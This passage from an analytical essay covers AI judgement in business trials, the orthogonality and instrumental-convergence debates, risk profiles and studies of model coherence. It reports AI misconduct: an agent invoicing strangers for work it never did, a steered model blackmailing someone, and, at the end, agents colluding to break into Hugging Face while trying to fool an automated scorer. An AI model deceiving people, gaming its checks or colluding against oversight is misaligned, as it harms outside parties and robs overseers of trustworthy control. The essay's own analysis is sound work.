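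A café in Stockholm managed by an AI called Mona gives clearer evidence about judgement. Mona, then running on Google's Gemini, handled the setup well. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that it arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. But it then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and on some days forgot to order bread. Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited memory, since it lost track of earlier orders, but memory doesn't explain every mistake. Andon Labs' own account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, says that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded.

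The most recent report, from November 2026, describes a worse mistake. Over the summer, Mona noticed that unsold pastries were going to waste, so it stopped ordering fresh food. According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*, waste fell, but so did sales, as people came in for lunch and left again. Anyone behind the counter would have seen them leave, but the cabinet was still empty after Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model.

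In a harsher trial, Bottleneck Labs gave seven leading models a computer and $300 each, and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned anything. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and Muse put itself to sleep for more than 40 hours. Bottleneck Labs is a little-known company reporting its own experiment. Many people with $300 and three days would also earn nothing, though most would not bill strangers for work they hadn't done.

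### Half a million lines in eleven days

Over the same period, AI systems carried out practical work on a scale no small team could match. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that made Bun crash. Projects like this have a bad reputation, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years.

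Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, says that Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days, with about 64 copies working at once at the peak. He puts the cost at around $165,000 and thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year. The work went roughly like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide.
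2. One copy translated each file. At least two others, which saw only the changes and not the reasons for them, looked for faults, and another made corrections.
3. More copies fixed errors until the program would compile, meaning that the computer could turn the code into a working program.
4. They then ran Bun's existing tests, which make over a million separate checks, and kept fixing failures until every test passed.

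Two minutes into the full translation, the copies began to overwrite one another's work, so Sumner had Claude change their instructions. When he found bad code, he usually changed the process that produced it instead of correcting the code by hand. The finished version had 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all since fixed.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun, so his account needs outside confirmation. The programmer Simon Willison examined his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found convincing signs that it was running on the new version. His finding confirms that the port works well enough to use, but it doesn't confirm the cost or the comparison with three engineers.

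Claude did a year's work for three engineers, while an AI manager couldn't keep a café in pastries. The conditions were very different:

| | Porting Bun | Running a shop or café |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | The existing tests pass | People buy things and come back |
| When mistakes show | Often as soon as the tests run | Perhaps never, if a customer leaves quietly |
| Other people | No customers to deal with during the port | Customers, suppliers and staff, some of whom try to trick the machine |
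| Undoing a mistake | Engineers can restore an earlier version | Nobody can un-order 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes |
| Supervision | One engineer who knew the program, watching on most days | People who step in when something goes wrong |

The models also differed, since Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5, which was much stronger than the model Luna started with. But a smaller trial showed the same contrast within a single model. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that had 24 hours to expand an existing phone app. The agent made sound changes to the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue.

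Sumner also supplied much of the practical judgement himself. He decided to translate everything at once, to keep the old structure and to try three files before attempting all 1,448. The copies could then use the tests to check whether their work was right. A café has no such tests, so its manager has to notice what is going wrong without them.

### Machines that know when to ask

Some researchers want to build that kind of judgement directly. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), whose team includes Mitchell, argue in *Imagining and Building Wise Machines* that AI has become smarter without becoming correspondingly wiser. They treat wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis can't solve, because the situation is new, the goals are unclear or too much is uncertain. Some of these strategies deal with the problem itself, such as a rule of thumb. Others are metacognitive, which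 means that they manage one's own thinking, including when to trust the rule of thumb. Johnson and colleagues think current AI is particularly weak at the second kind, and three examples are central to their proposal:

- Intellectual humility is knowing the limits of one's knowledge. Mona could have asked the staff whether the café had a stove.
- Taking in other viewpoints means finding out how things look to the people involved. The baristas knew why customers were leaving.
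- Adapting to context means recognising when a familiar rule doesn't fit. Cutting waste is usually sensible, but not when it leaves a café without food.

Knowing one's limits can be very valuable, even without any extra knowledge of the world. Suppose two managers each place 100 orders and would get 20 wrong. Each wrong order costs $100. Asking a colleague about an order costs $2 and always prevents the mistake. One manager knows which 20 orders are doubtful and asks about those, which costs $40. The other is equally confident about all 100, never asks, and loses $2,000. Asking about every order would cost $200, so even a manager with no idea which ones were doubtful would save money by doing so. Claudius's checklists worked somewhat like asking about every order.

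This may be a further ability or just intelligence applied well. If intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in many environments, as Legg and Hutter define it, the manager who asks is simply more intelligent. Johnson and colleagues could accept that and still be right that developers need to work on metacognition separately. Gottfredson's objection to Sternberg also applies here, because showing that a skill is useful doesn't show that it is separate from the others. To show that it is separate, researchers would need to find models that are equally good at ordinary problems but differ reliably in how accurately they predict their own errors, and then show that this difference predicts how well they run things.

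### Late or never

Claudius lost money running the vending machine in its first month but was making a profit by the end of the year, which suggests that practical ability develops late. The shop and the café suggest that AI managers may have to develop it again in each new place. This would be true if they were like the Brazilian street vendors, and much of their skill did not carry over to other settings.

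The most useful measure is how long a system takes to become competent in a new setting. If its first business takes six months of corrections, the second takes three months and the third a few weeks, the system is acquiring a general skill, and its early failures are weak evidence about later models. If every business takes six months, it is only collecting local knowledge. A superintelligence could collect a lot of local knowledge by running thousands of businesses at once, but it would be clumsy in unfamiliar situations, and it would presumably face several of these in trying to take over the world.

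A trial would also have to give human managers the same budget, premises and difficult customers, and count how often someone had to rescue each manager. If several generations of models kept improving at mathematics and programming but needed rescuing just as often, that would be good evidence of a lasting gap. Fewer rescues, without new checklists or tools to explain the drop, would suggest that the models were catching up.

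An AI will sometimes fail because it lacks permission, not skill. If an AI manager does well as soon as a person signs the lease and vouches for it at the bank, it already had the ability. The lack of permission could last for decades or end with a change in the law, however intelligent the AI is.

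## Whether a broader mind would choose better goals

An AI system could have every ability discussed so far and use them all to do something terrible. Many people hope that a broad enough mind wouldn't. *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (2026) describes an unspoken assumption that more intelligent machines will also be more moral. Spelled out, the hope has four steps:

1. A superintelligence understands people, their feelings and moral arguments better than anyone does.
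2. This understanding lets it see that some goals are better than others.
3. Once it sees this, it wants the better goals.
4. It acts on them, even if its makers gave it a different goal.

The first step follows from Bostrom's definition, since moral reasoning is surely one of the "domains of interest". Most of the dispute is about the third step.

Human history gives a little support to the hope that a broader mind would choose better goals. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), Dung repeats Aaronson's point that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, and that most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria. But many of those who left were Jewish and had lost their posts, so they didn't need unusual intelligence to oppose the regime. The others were human and had presumably cared about people since childhood. Their intelligence may have shown them what Nazism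 would do to things they already valued, without giving them new values.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The standard reply to the hope that a broader mind would choose better goals is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, claims that intelligence of nearly any level "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal". A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the decimals of pi for ever.

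By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His example is a man, imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. The man would rather be in agony next Tuesday than have a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom replies that the man may still be highly intelligent, because he can plan his painful Tuesdays flawlessly.

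Bostrom argues that even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, a machine might lack the faculty for understanding them and still be a superb planner. This is a good argument if a superintelligence is only a superb planner. It is less convincing if a superintelligence exceeds people in virtually all domains, because lacking a faculty that ordinary people have would be a very large exception to that.

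Nick Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence required "general wisdom". If wisdom includes having good aims, as Aristotle thought, then a superintelligence has good aims by definition. But a machine that surpassed us at everything except wisdom could still be extremely dangerous, even though it would not count as a superintelligence.

The thesis is also only about what is possible, not how likely any combination is or whether developers could easily give a machine the goal they wanted. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so doesn't stay intelligent for long. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the modest claim that a hostile AI is possible and then behave as if they had shown that it is likely. This is a fair criticism of estimates of danger, but the modest claim is enough to refute the view that a superintelligence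 is bound to be good.

### An argument that may change its meaning halfway

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, state the usual argument for worrying about superintelligence as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity, such as a risk of extinction.

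They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. The first is plausible if we imagine a mind like ours with much more ability, which they call general intelligence. The second is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal without questioning it. If the meaning changes, the conclusion doesn't follow. The same mistake would let us conclude that feathers can't be dark, because feathers are light and nothing light is dark. Saying that general intelligence includes the instrumental kind doesn't help, because orthogonality would then hold for only one part of the mind.

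Müller and Cannon then try using a single meaning of "intelligence" throughout, taking both premises to be about general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, and someone brought up to count grains of sand might come to think it a waste of a life. A mind that greatly exceeds ours should be able to do the same. To defend orthogonality, one would have to say that such a mind couldn't reflect on its goals, or wouldn't, or would never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon object that people sometimes do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones.

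Now suppose that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaZero plays chess better than any human and threatens nobody, because it evaluates only positions on the board. To become dangerous, a chess program would have to take into account that it can't win if somebody switches it off, or that more electricity would improve its play. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who may see that the army should lose this battle to win the war.

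But if a machine can think that far beyond its original task, it is hard to see why it couldn't also question its goal. They imagine a program for the board game Go that can work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, but that, because of a limit that seems arbitrary, can't arrive at the thought that "some things are more important than me winning at Go".

Müller and Cannon also consider two assumptions that might rescue the argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so no one could discover a better one by reflecting. They reply that people who warn about AI seldom say this, and that "risk" would then mean only a risk judged by the speaker's own values. The second is that a machine could know which goal is right and have no motivation to pursue it. They accept that this may be possible, but think it needs its own defence. They give this assumption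 only a page, although Dung's later defence of orthogonality relies on it.

### Paperclips on Mount Kebnekaise

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the argument needs only one meaning. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, says he can't think of any part of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal or other, so he counts all of it as instrumental. He then goes through the four ways of defending orthogonality:

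| Possible defence | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| It can't reflect on its goals | No, because people can, and it has all our abilities |
| It can, but doesn't | Uncertain, and perhaps a matter of design |
| It reflects, but doesn't revise them | Usually true |
| It revises them, but doesn't act on the new ones | No, because a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve |

Dung's case rests on the third row. A machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for comparing goals is how many paperclips each would produce. It will make more if it keeps its current goal, so it does. Dung compares the machine to a footballer who wants his team to win. The footballer has a reason to keep that wish, because if it changed, he might end up playing for the other side.

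There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a stronger AI orders the machine to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If the machine agrees, the stronger AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The machine gives up its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

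Häggström also argues that the Go program can certainly consider whether killing everyone would be bad, but may not conclude that it would be. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to believe false claims, and whether this claim is false depends on what "bad" means. If it means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone isn't bad, other things being equal. If it means "causes suffering", the program can agree that killing everyone is bad and still have no goal of avoiding it.

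This answers the charge that the argument has to change its meaning. Both premises can be about a mind that has all our abilities and uses them for its goals, and the conclusion then follows. It doesn't establish the second premise, however. Häggström shows that a mind that judges every possible goal by its present one will usually keep the one it has, but Müller and Cannon were asking why a mind with our abilities would judge goals only that way.

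The biologist Patrik Lindenfors put much the same question to Häggström, who replied that if the machine did switch to a worthier goal, then maximising paperclips had never really been its final goal. Häggström later concedes that this reply is a little circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of that sort. So he has shown only that a mind able to reflect on its goals may keep them, not that it will. That is enough to conclude that there is a risk, but not to tell whether the risk is large or tiny.

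### Whether reason can correct desire

This question reflects an old disagreement about what reason can do. David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. A man who learns that his soup is poisoned will put down the spoon only if he wants to live. On this view, better understanding helps a mind get what it wants but can't by itself supply a new final goal. Immanuel Kant thought that a more rational being would see more clearly what is right and be more strongly motivated to do it.

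A follower of Hume can accept that if a machine already cares about people, it will treat them better as it comes to understand them better. But greater understanding would also make a swindler better at cheating people.

Bostrom says the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate action. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, a strong enough desire for something else might override them, or a very intelligent machine might never form them.

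Moral realists believe that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants. Häggström points out that these truths would make a superintelligence good only if any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them and would act on them once it did. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and admits that, if true, it would defeat most of his argument.

The last of the three is a strong form of moral internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements necessarily motivate. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% towards internalism. On those figures alone, between about 6% and 41% could accept or lean towards both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure may be fairly low. Many internalists also hold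 only a weaker view, for example that moral judgements motivate psychologically normal people, and a superintelligence might not be psychologically normal.

Even a perfectly moral superintelligence might not be good for us. If pleasure and suffering were all that mattered, it might have a duty to turn every available atom, including ours, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. In a passage that Häggström quotes from the 2014 book, Bostrom suggests a compromise in which almost all of the accessible universe is used to produce pleasure and people keep the Milky Way. Anyone who expects us to be safe because a superintelligence will want good things is also assuming that the best goals leave room for human beings.

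### Petersen's machine that has to learn its goal

Häggström's paperclip machine knows exactly what it wants. The philosopher Steve Petersen thinks a real one probably wouldn't, and that this gives ethics a way in. The argument of Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, runs roughly like this:

1. Programmers can't write out a complicated goal in full. Even "make paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips too flimsy to hold paper.
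2. So the machine has to work out for itself what its goal is.
3. It does this by looking for coherence, which means adjusting its goals and beliefs until they fit together, without treating any of them as beyond revision.
4. Its goals also have to fit with those of its future selves. Software can copy and divide itself, so there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant.
5. Looking backwards, there is no sharp line between the machine and the people who made it, or between them and everyone else.
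6. So it settles its own goal by making everyone's goals fit together as well as it can, which is close to what ethical reasoning is.

For the fourth step, Petersen returns to the indifference to future Tuesdays. He borrows a character, Hortense, from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified that day and try to cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen concludes that a mind whose goals conflict over time like this hardly counts as a single agent.

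However, a mind can be coherent and cruel. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula who consistently tries to cause as much suffering as possible. Petersen grants that coherence alone might not stop this Caligula, so he adds the point about blurred lines between agents. But Caligula could accept that no sharp line separates him from his victims and conclude that he should suffer too. Knowing that his victims want the pain to stop doesn't make him share that goal, unless he already gives weight to the goals of anyone connected with him.

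The argument is more useful as advice to developers. If they build a machine that is unsure of its goal and treats people's wishes as evidence about what it should be, then understanding people better will improve its goals, but the good intentions will have come from the developers. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, and he admits that a machine with a simple goal that it didn't have to learn could still be very dangerous.

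### Pinker's eagles and Bostrom's tax return

Pinker doesn't expect machines to be either saints or tyrants. *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes his complaint that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In *We're told to fear robots*, an essay published in Popular Science, he compares these stories to a worry that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. He thinks the stories confuse intelligence with motivation. People have both intelligence and a taste for power, but a machine could be intelligent without wanting power.

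Pinker also says that goals are extraneous to intelligence. This is very nearly Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, so the two agree about more than one might expect.

He is less consistent about paperclips. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes him as saying that a system that pursued one goal and was oblivious to all others would be "artificially stupid". But if goals are extraneous to intelligence, pursuing a single goal can't in itself be stupid. He may mean that the system would have misunderstood what its owners wanted. Such a system would be a terrible product, and sensible companies would try not to build it, but it wouldn't necessarily be weak.

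Bostrom answers the main point by arguing that a machine may seek power without wanting it for its own sake. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, some things are useful for almost any final goal, including staying in existence, keeping the same goal, and getting better technology and more resources. He avoids calling these "drives", remarking that nobody would say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, though doing so helps most of them pursue what they do want.

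Even a modest goal can lead a machine to seek resources. In an example from Bostrom, a machine's goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it might be 99.9% sure that they meet the specifications, and one more inspection might make it 99.99% sure. If it gives up nothing it values by inspecting, and it always does whatever is most likely to succeed, it will inspect them again. It will also have a use for better instruments and for guards to protect the clips. But if the inspection carried even a 0.1% risk of ruining them, the machine would not do it, because the risk would exceed the gain of 0.09 percentage points.

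So the reply depends on what the machine is like and where it is. Bostrom accepts that more resources may not be worth the effort to an agent that can't easily get and use them, or to one with equally powerful rivals. A machine whose only goal is to answer the question in front of it has little reason to acquire a power station. Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't include a wish to dominate, but that is a poor reason to feel safe from a machine with a large, open-ended goal. If such a machine were also socially skilled, it might get most of what it needed through polite requests.

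### Good advice from a bad adviser

Suppose a woman confesses to her bank's AI system that she has been taking money from her elderly father's account. The system gives her excellent advice. It tells her to admit it before he finds out, helps her plan how to pay him back and suggests how to begin the conversation. Later that day, it moves the father's savings into an account that earns more for the bank and less for him, and words the letter telling him about it so that he won't notice.

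Dung has a starker example, in which a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. He compares such systems to amoralists, people who understand morality very well in theory but don't feel moved by it. An amoralist could even be a professor of moral philosophy. Strong internalists would say that the professor doesn't sincerely judge anything to be wrong, or doesn't really grasp what the word means. They could say the same about the bank's system, but even if they were right, the father would lose the same amount of money.

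The system's behaviour could have several explanations:

- It knows that the letter is dishonest and doesn't care.
- It cares somewhat about honesty, but more about the bank's profits.
- It didn't connect the letter with what it knows about honesty, much as Claudius could do arithmetic but didn't always use it in the shop.
- It was only producing the kind of thing people write when someone asks for moral advice.

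One test is to show the system its own letter and ask what it would say to a person who had written it. If it calls the letter dishonest and stops writing others like it, even when nobody checks, it had probably failed to apply what it knew. If it agrees that the letter is dishonest and then hides the next one better, ignorance doesn't explain its behavior. Writing another such letter without hiding it better would be weaker evidence, because Claudius also went back to giving discounts after agreeing to stop.

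If the system knows that what it is doing is wrong and carries on, then moral knowledge doesn't guarantee moral motives, at least if giving the right answers counts as knowledge. This doesn't show how often a system has the knowledge without the motives. Sofroniew and colleagues' steering experiments also suggest that knowledge isn't enough, since making Claude more "desperate" made it far more likely to blackmail someone, presumably without changing what it knew about right and wrong.

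The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to what matters morally and learning to respond to the facts may in practice depend on each other. He bases this partly on evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, developers might find it hard to remove a system's moral sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve problems. Dung replies that moral sensitivity is itself an ability, and a system can have an ability without wanting to use it for good.

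Dung says that to undermine orthogonality, one would have to show that a system needs particular goals to have or learn certain abilities. Current training methods suggest that it doesn't. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to collect as much reward as it can, and developers can reward nearly anything. Some programs have learned to move in endless circles in a video game because this earned points. But a video game is much simpler than the world, and Dung leaves open whether a system could learn a wide range of real-world skills no matter what it was rewarded for.

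An experiment could test this more directly. Researchers could train copies of one model to make money in a simulated business. Half would then learn much more about what people feel and want, with no reward for kindness, while the other half would learn the same amount of chemistry. The researchers would then put all the copies in situations where helping somebody costs money, and which they couldn't recognise as tests. If the copies that had studied people gave up more profit, and the result held for other models and other goals, that would be good evidence that understanding changes motives. If they only got better at selling, that would count against the idea.

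Most of what a model can read about people was written by people, who praise kindness and condemn cruelty as they write. If a model became kinder after reading it, it would be hard to tell whether the model had understood why kindness is good or had just picked up the habit.

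## What each picture leads people to expect about danger

People who picture a superintelligence as a very clever planner will worry mostly about its plans, while those who expect uneven abilities will also worry about its blunders and about the people who use it. The table compares five cognitive profiles. Most entries are inferences from what each ability does, and a real system could fit several rows.

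| Profile | Expected behaviour | Likeliest harm | First warning sign | Safeguard that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman at everything | Pursues its goals skilfully, through people as well as machines | Takes control of things people need, if its goals leave people out | It behaves better when it can tell that someone is testing it | Getting its goals right before anyone gives it much power |
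| Savant in a few dangerous fields | Gives brilliant help in those fields to whoever asks | Somebody uses it in an attack | A jump in its test scores in one of those fields | Limits on who can use it, and better protection for likely targets |
| Socially gifted but indifferent | Charms people while serving its own goals or its owner's | Manipulation of very many people, or people who come to depend on it | Users rate it highly while their lives get worse | Checks on what happens to users, by someone who doesn't profit from them |
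| Brilliant but practically clumsy | Solves hard problems and misses obvious facts | A serious accident | Confident mistakes that a beginner would catch | Small trials, actions that people can undo, and someone able to stop it |
| Broad and caring | Helps people, and asks when it is unsure | Takes decisions away from people for their own good | It starts deciding for people without asking, and is usually right | People's right to refuse its help and to replace it |

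Most arguments that AI might take over the world concern a system that is superhuman at everything. Such a system would also be superhuman at recognising tests, so its developers might never see a warning sign. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) doubts that its goals would go wrong badly enough to cause a catastrophe. Programs sometimes learn the wrong goal, such as collecting keys in a game and ignoring the chests that the keys open. But many of these programs were very simple, and the paper says any current language model could explain the mistake. This offers limited reassurance, because a machine can explain what is wrong with an action and still do it.

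The danger from a savant is easier to detect early, because researchers can test for a dangerous skill before anyone misuses it. The danger from the socially gifted system is harder to detect, since the people it harms may enjoy its company and defend it. A clumsy system's mistakes give plenty of warning if it is first used where they do little harm. The AI manager that ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove did little damage, but the same kind of mistake at a chemical plant could kill people.

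The caring system would probably be the safest of the five, but its warning sign looks like good service. If it books a man's operation without asking him and the operation saves his life, few people will complain. Everyone may have stopped checking its decisions by the time it makes one that he would have hated.

These safeguards can't replace one another. Limiting who may use a system doesn't stop it from making stupid mistakes, and a person watching for stupid mistakes may not notice that a charming system is cheating its users. Developers who misjudge a system's profile could therefore spend a lot on safety and still leave out the safeguard they needed.

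### Whether a savant is enough

Sotos, a doctor and retired US Air Force colonel, thinks people should worry about savants before superintelligences. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A mind that can't communicate or act on the world harms nobody. It does harm through "peripheral systems", such as weapons, laboratories and words.
2. Some peripheral systems that could end civilisation already exist, and people control them.
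3. A malicious person with savant software could use these systems without any help from a superintelligence.
4. Savant software for biology will come before superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to be excellent at biology too.
5. So by the time a superintelligence appears, most of the danger will already exist, and it will add little.

Sotos uses Stalin to show how much the peripheral system matters. Stalin's brain was not superintelligent, but the Soviet security apparatus let him kill a million people in two years. Sotos says the same brain could not have done so in Switzerland.

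Sotos first quotes Bostrom's definition as "virtually all domains of interest", but the fourth step shortens this to "all domains of interest". A superintelligence could have a gap in biology and still meet the original definition. A general system might also get better at biology and everything else at the same time, without anyone first building a separate savant.

Sotos measures how much danger a superintelligence would add by supposing that N people could each end civilisation, and that each has the same small chance P of doing so in any year. Civilisation's median lifespan is then about 0.693/(N × P) years, which is 231 years for 3,000 people with a one-in-a-million chance each. Adding one more person, or a machine exactly as dangerous as one person, shortens the median by 28 days. If there are already 30,000 such people, the same addition shortens it by less than seven hours.

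The superintelligence hardly matters in this calculation because Sotos has assumed that it is no more dangerous than one biologist. He then tries a machine with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which he says is equivalent to about 50,000 people. Putting that machine into his formula gives a different picture:

| People who could end civilisation | Median time without the machine | Median time with the machine |
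|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 13 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 9 years |
| 180,000 | Just under 4 years | 3 years |

In the first row, the machine accounts for nearly all of the danger. In the last row it adds little, because people alone would probably end civilisation within a few years. Sotos's figure of 180,000 is the number of people who published at least five scientific articles involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, which he admits is a rough estimate of how many have the necessary skill.

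If each of 180,000 people had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying civilisation every year, civilisation had about a 41% chance of surviving the five years since he wrote, so its survival is only weak evidence against him. But he says that one in a million is probably too low. At ten in a million, the chance of surviving would have been about one in 8,000. Either far fewer people have the skill or they are much less likely to use it, and either way a superintelligence would add more danger than he suggests.

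The formula also treats everyone as acting independently. A superintelligence might teach thousands of people to do what only a few could do before, or it might help the police find those people. Sotos dismisses the hope of protection by a benevolent superintelligence as a literal *deus ex machina*, but a much less powerful machine could still change how dangerous other people are.

His practical advice still holds despite these objections. Protecting the things an attacker would need helps against a malicious person, a savant or a superintelligence, whichever comes first. Sotos adds that snakes kill 100,000 people a year despite their tiny brains. Even a brilliant plan may need equipment or materials that take months to make, which gives people time to stop it.

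### From High to Critical

OpenAI classifies its models by how much harm their hacking skills could make possible. As a precaution, it first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "High" in February 2026. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" model. Between those dates, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a day to find customers for an app and gained five users.

This supports Sotos's view of the order of events, in which a system can become dangerous in one field while it is still mediocre in others. People who wait for a machine that beats them at everything will therefore wait too long. The evidence doesn't support his claim about savants in the strict sense, because these models are also very good at mathematics, programming and writing. Someone who holds the single-scale view could say that a general improvement made the models better at hacking and much else.

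The labels are also OpenAI's own judgement of what could happen, and a model capable of terrible damage may never cause any. The seven months between the two announcements do not measure how fast the skill grew, because the company applied the first label as a precaution.

Sotos's savant needs a malicious person to give it a purpose, whereas a machine that caused a catastrophe by itself would have to keep to a purpose of its own.

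### Whether machines keep to one goal

The paperclip machine is frightening because everything it does serves the same goal. It would have to keep to that goal over thousands of steps as it bought steel, deceived its owners and built factories. A machine whose goal kept switching between making paperclips and making staples would spend much of its time undoing its own work. It could still cause a disaster, but one more like an industrial accident than a deliberate takeover.

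Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested which kind of failure to expect by dividing models' errors into two parts. Suppose two archers aim at the centre of a target. One always hits 3 cm to the left, while the other hits 3 cm to the left half of the time and 3 cm to the right the other half. Their average squared error is the same:

- The first archer's error is all *bias*, a consistent miss in one direction. Bias² is 9 and variance is 0.
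- The second archer's error is all *variance*, or inconsistency. Bias² is 0 and variance is 9.

Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, so the first archer scores 0% and the second 100%. A machine that consistently pursues the wrong goal is like the first archer, and a "hot mess" is like the second.

They ran models on the same questions repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, including science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. Errors were less coherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty didn't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also less coherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. On a question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4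 gave a different response almost every time.

Model size had a mixed effect. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as coherent or less so, but the trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger models learned to aim for the right place faster than they learned to move there steadily.

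These results count against the assumption that a more intelligent machine will automatically be more single-minded. But error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more consistent. If a model's bias² falls from 9 to 0.5 and its variance from 1 to 0.5, its error-incoherence rises from 10% to 50%, although its variance has halved. A machine can therefore become more of a "hot mess" by this measure and still be better at carrying out a long plan.

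Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object that a model's answers can vary without it being incoherent, because a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference between the options. They wrote 175 short questions meant to avoid both problems, asked each model every question 20 times, and had another model group the answers into positions that nobody could sincerely hold at the same time. A model that always takes the same position scores 1, and one that divides its answers equally between two positions scores 2. The leading models averaged about 1.06.

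Models that researchers had deliberately corrupted with narrow training did much worse. One that had learned to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Another had learned harmless details that together matched Hitler's biography. When asked who it was, it often claimed to be Hitler, but it was equally likely to answer "Hitler" when users asked who they themselves were. Safety researchers use such models as stand-ins for machines with bad goals, but a model this confused is a poor guide to how a machine with a steady bad goal would behave.

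Graham and colleagues also say that most of the usual measures of consistency show the opposite trend in Hägele and colleagues' own data. They describe the earlier paper as claiming that coherence falls as models get larger, but Hägele and colleagues say that this depends on the experiment. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Graham and colleagues tested only short answers, and a model can express consistent opinions in those but still become incoherent partway through a long task.

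More capable machines could also learn to correct their own inconsistency. In one test, Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers to each question, and variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. They point out that averaging is often impossible in the real world, where a machine can't undo an action and try again. They also warn that bias could become the main source of error if developers reward a machine for the wrong thing.

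### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a test of hacking skills contacted one another, and hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outside investigators study the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model was an internal prototype not intended for release.

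The agents seem to have had a very small goal. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but thought an automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. They spent most of their effort trying to fool this scorer, and carried out the attack mainly to learn how it worked.

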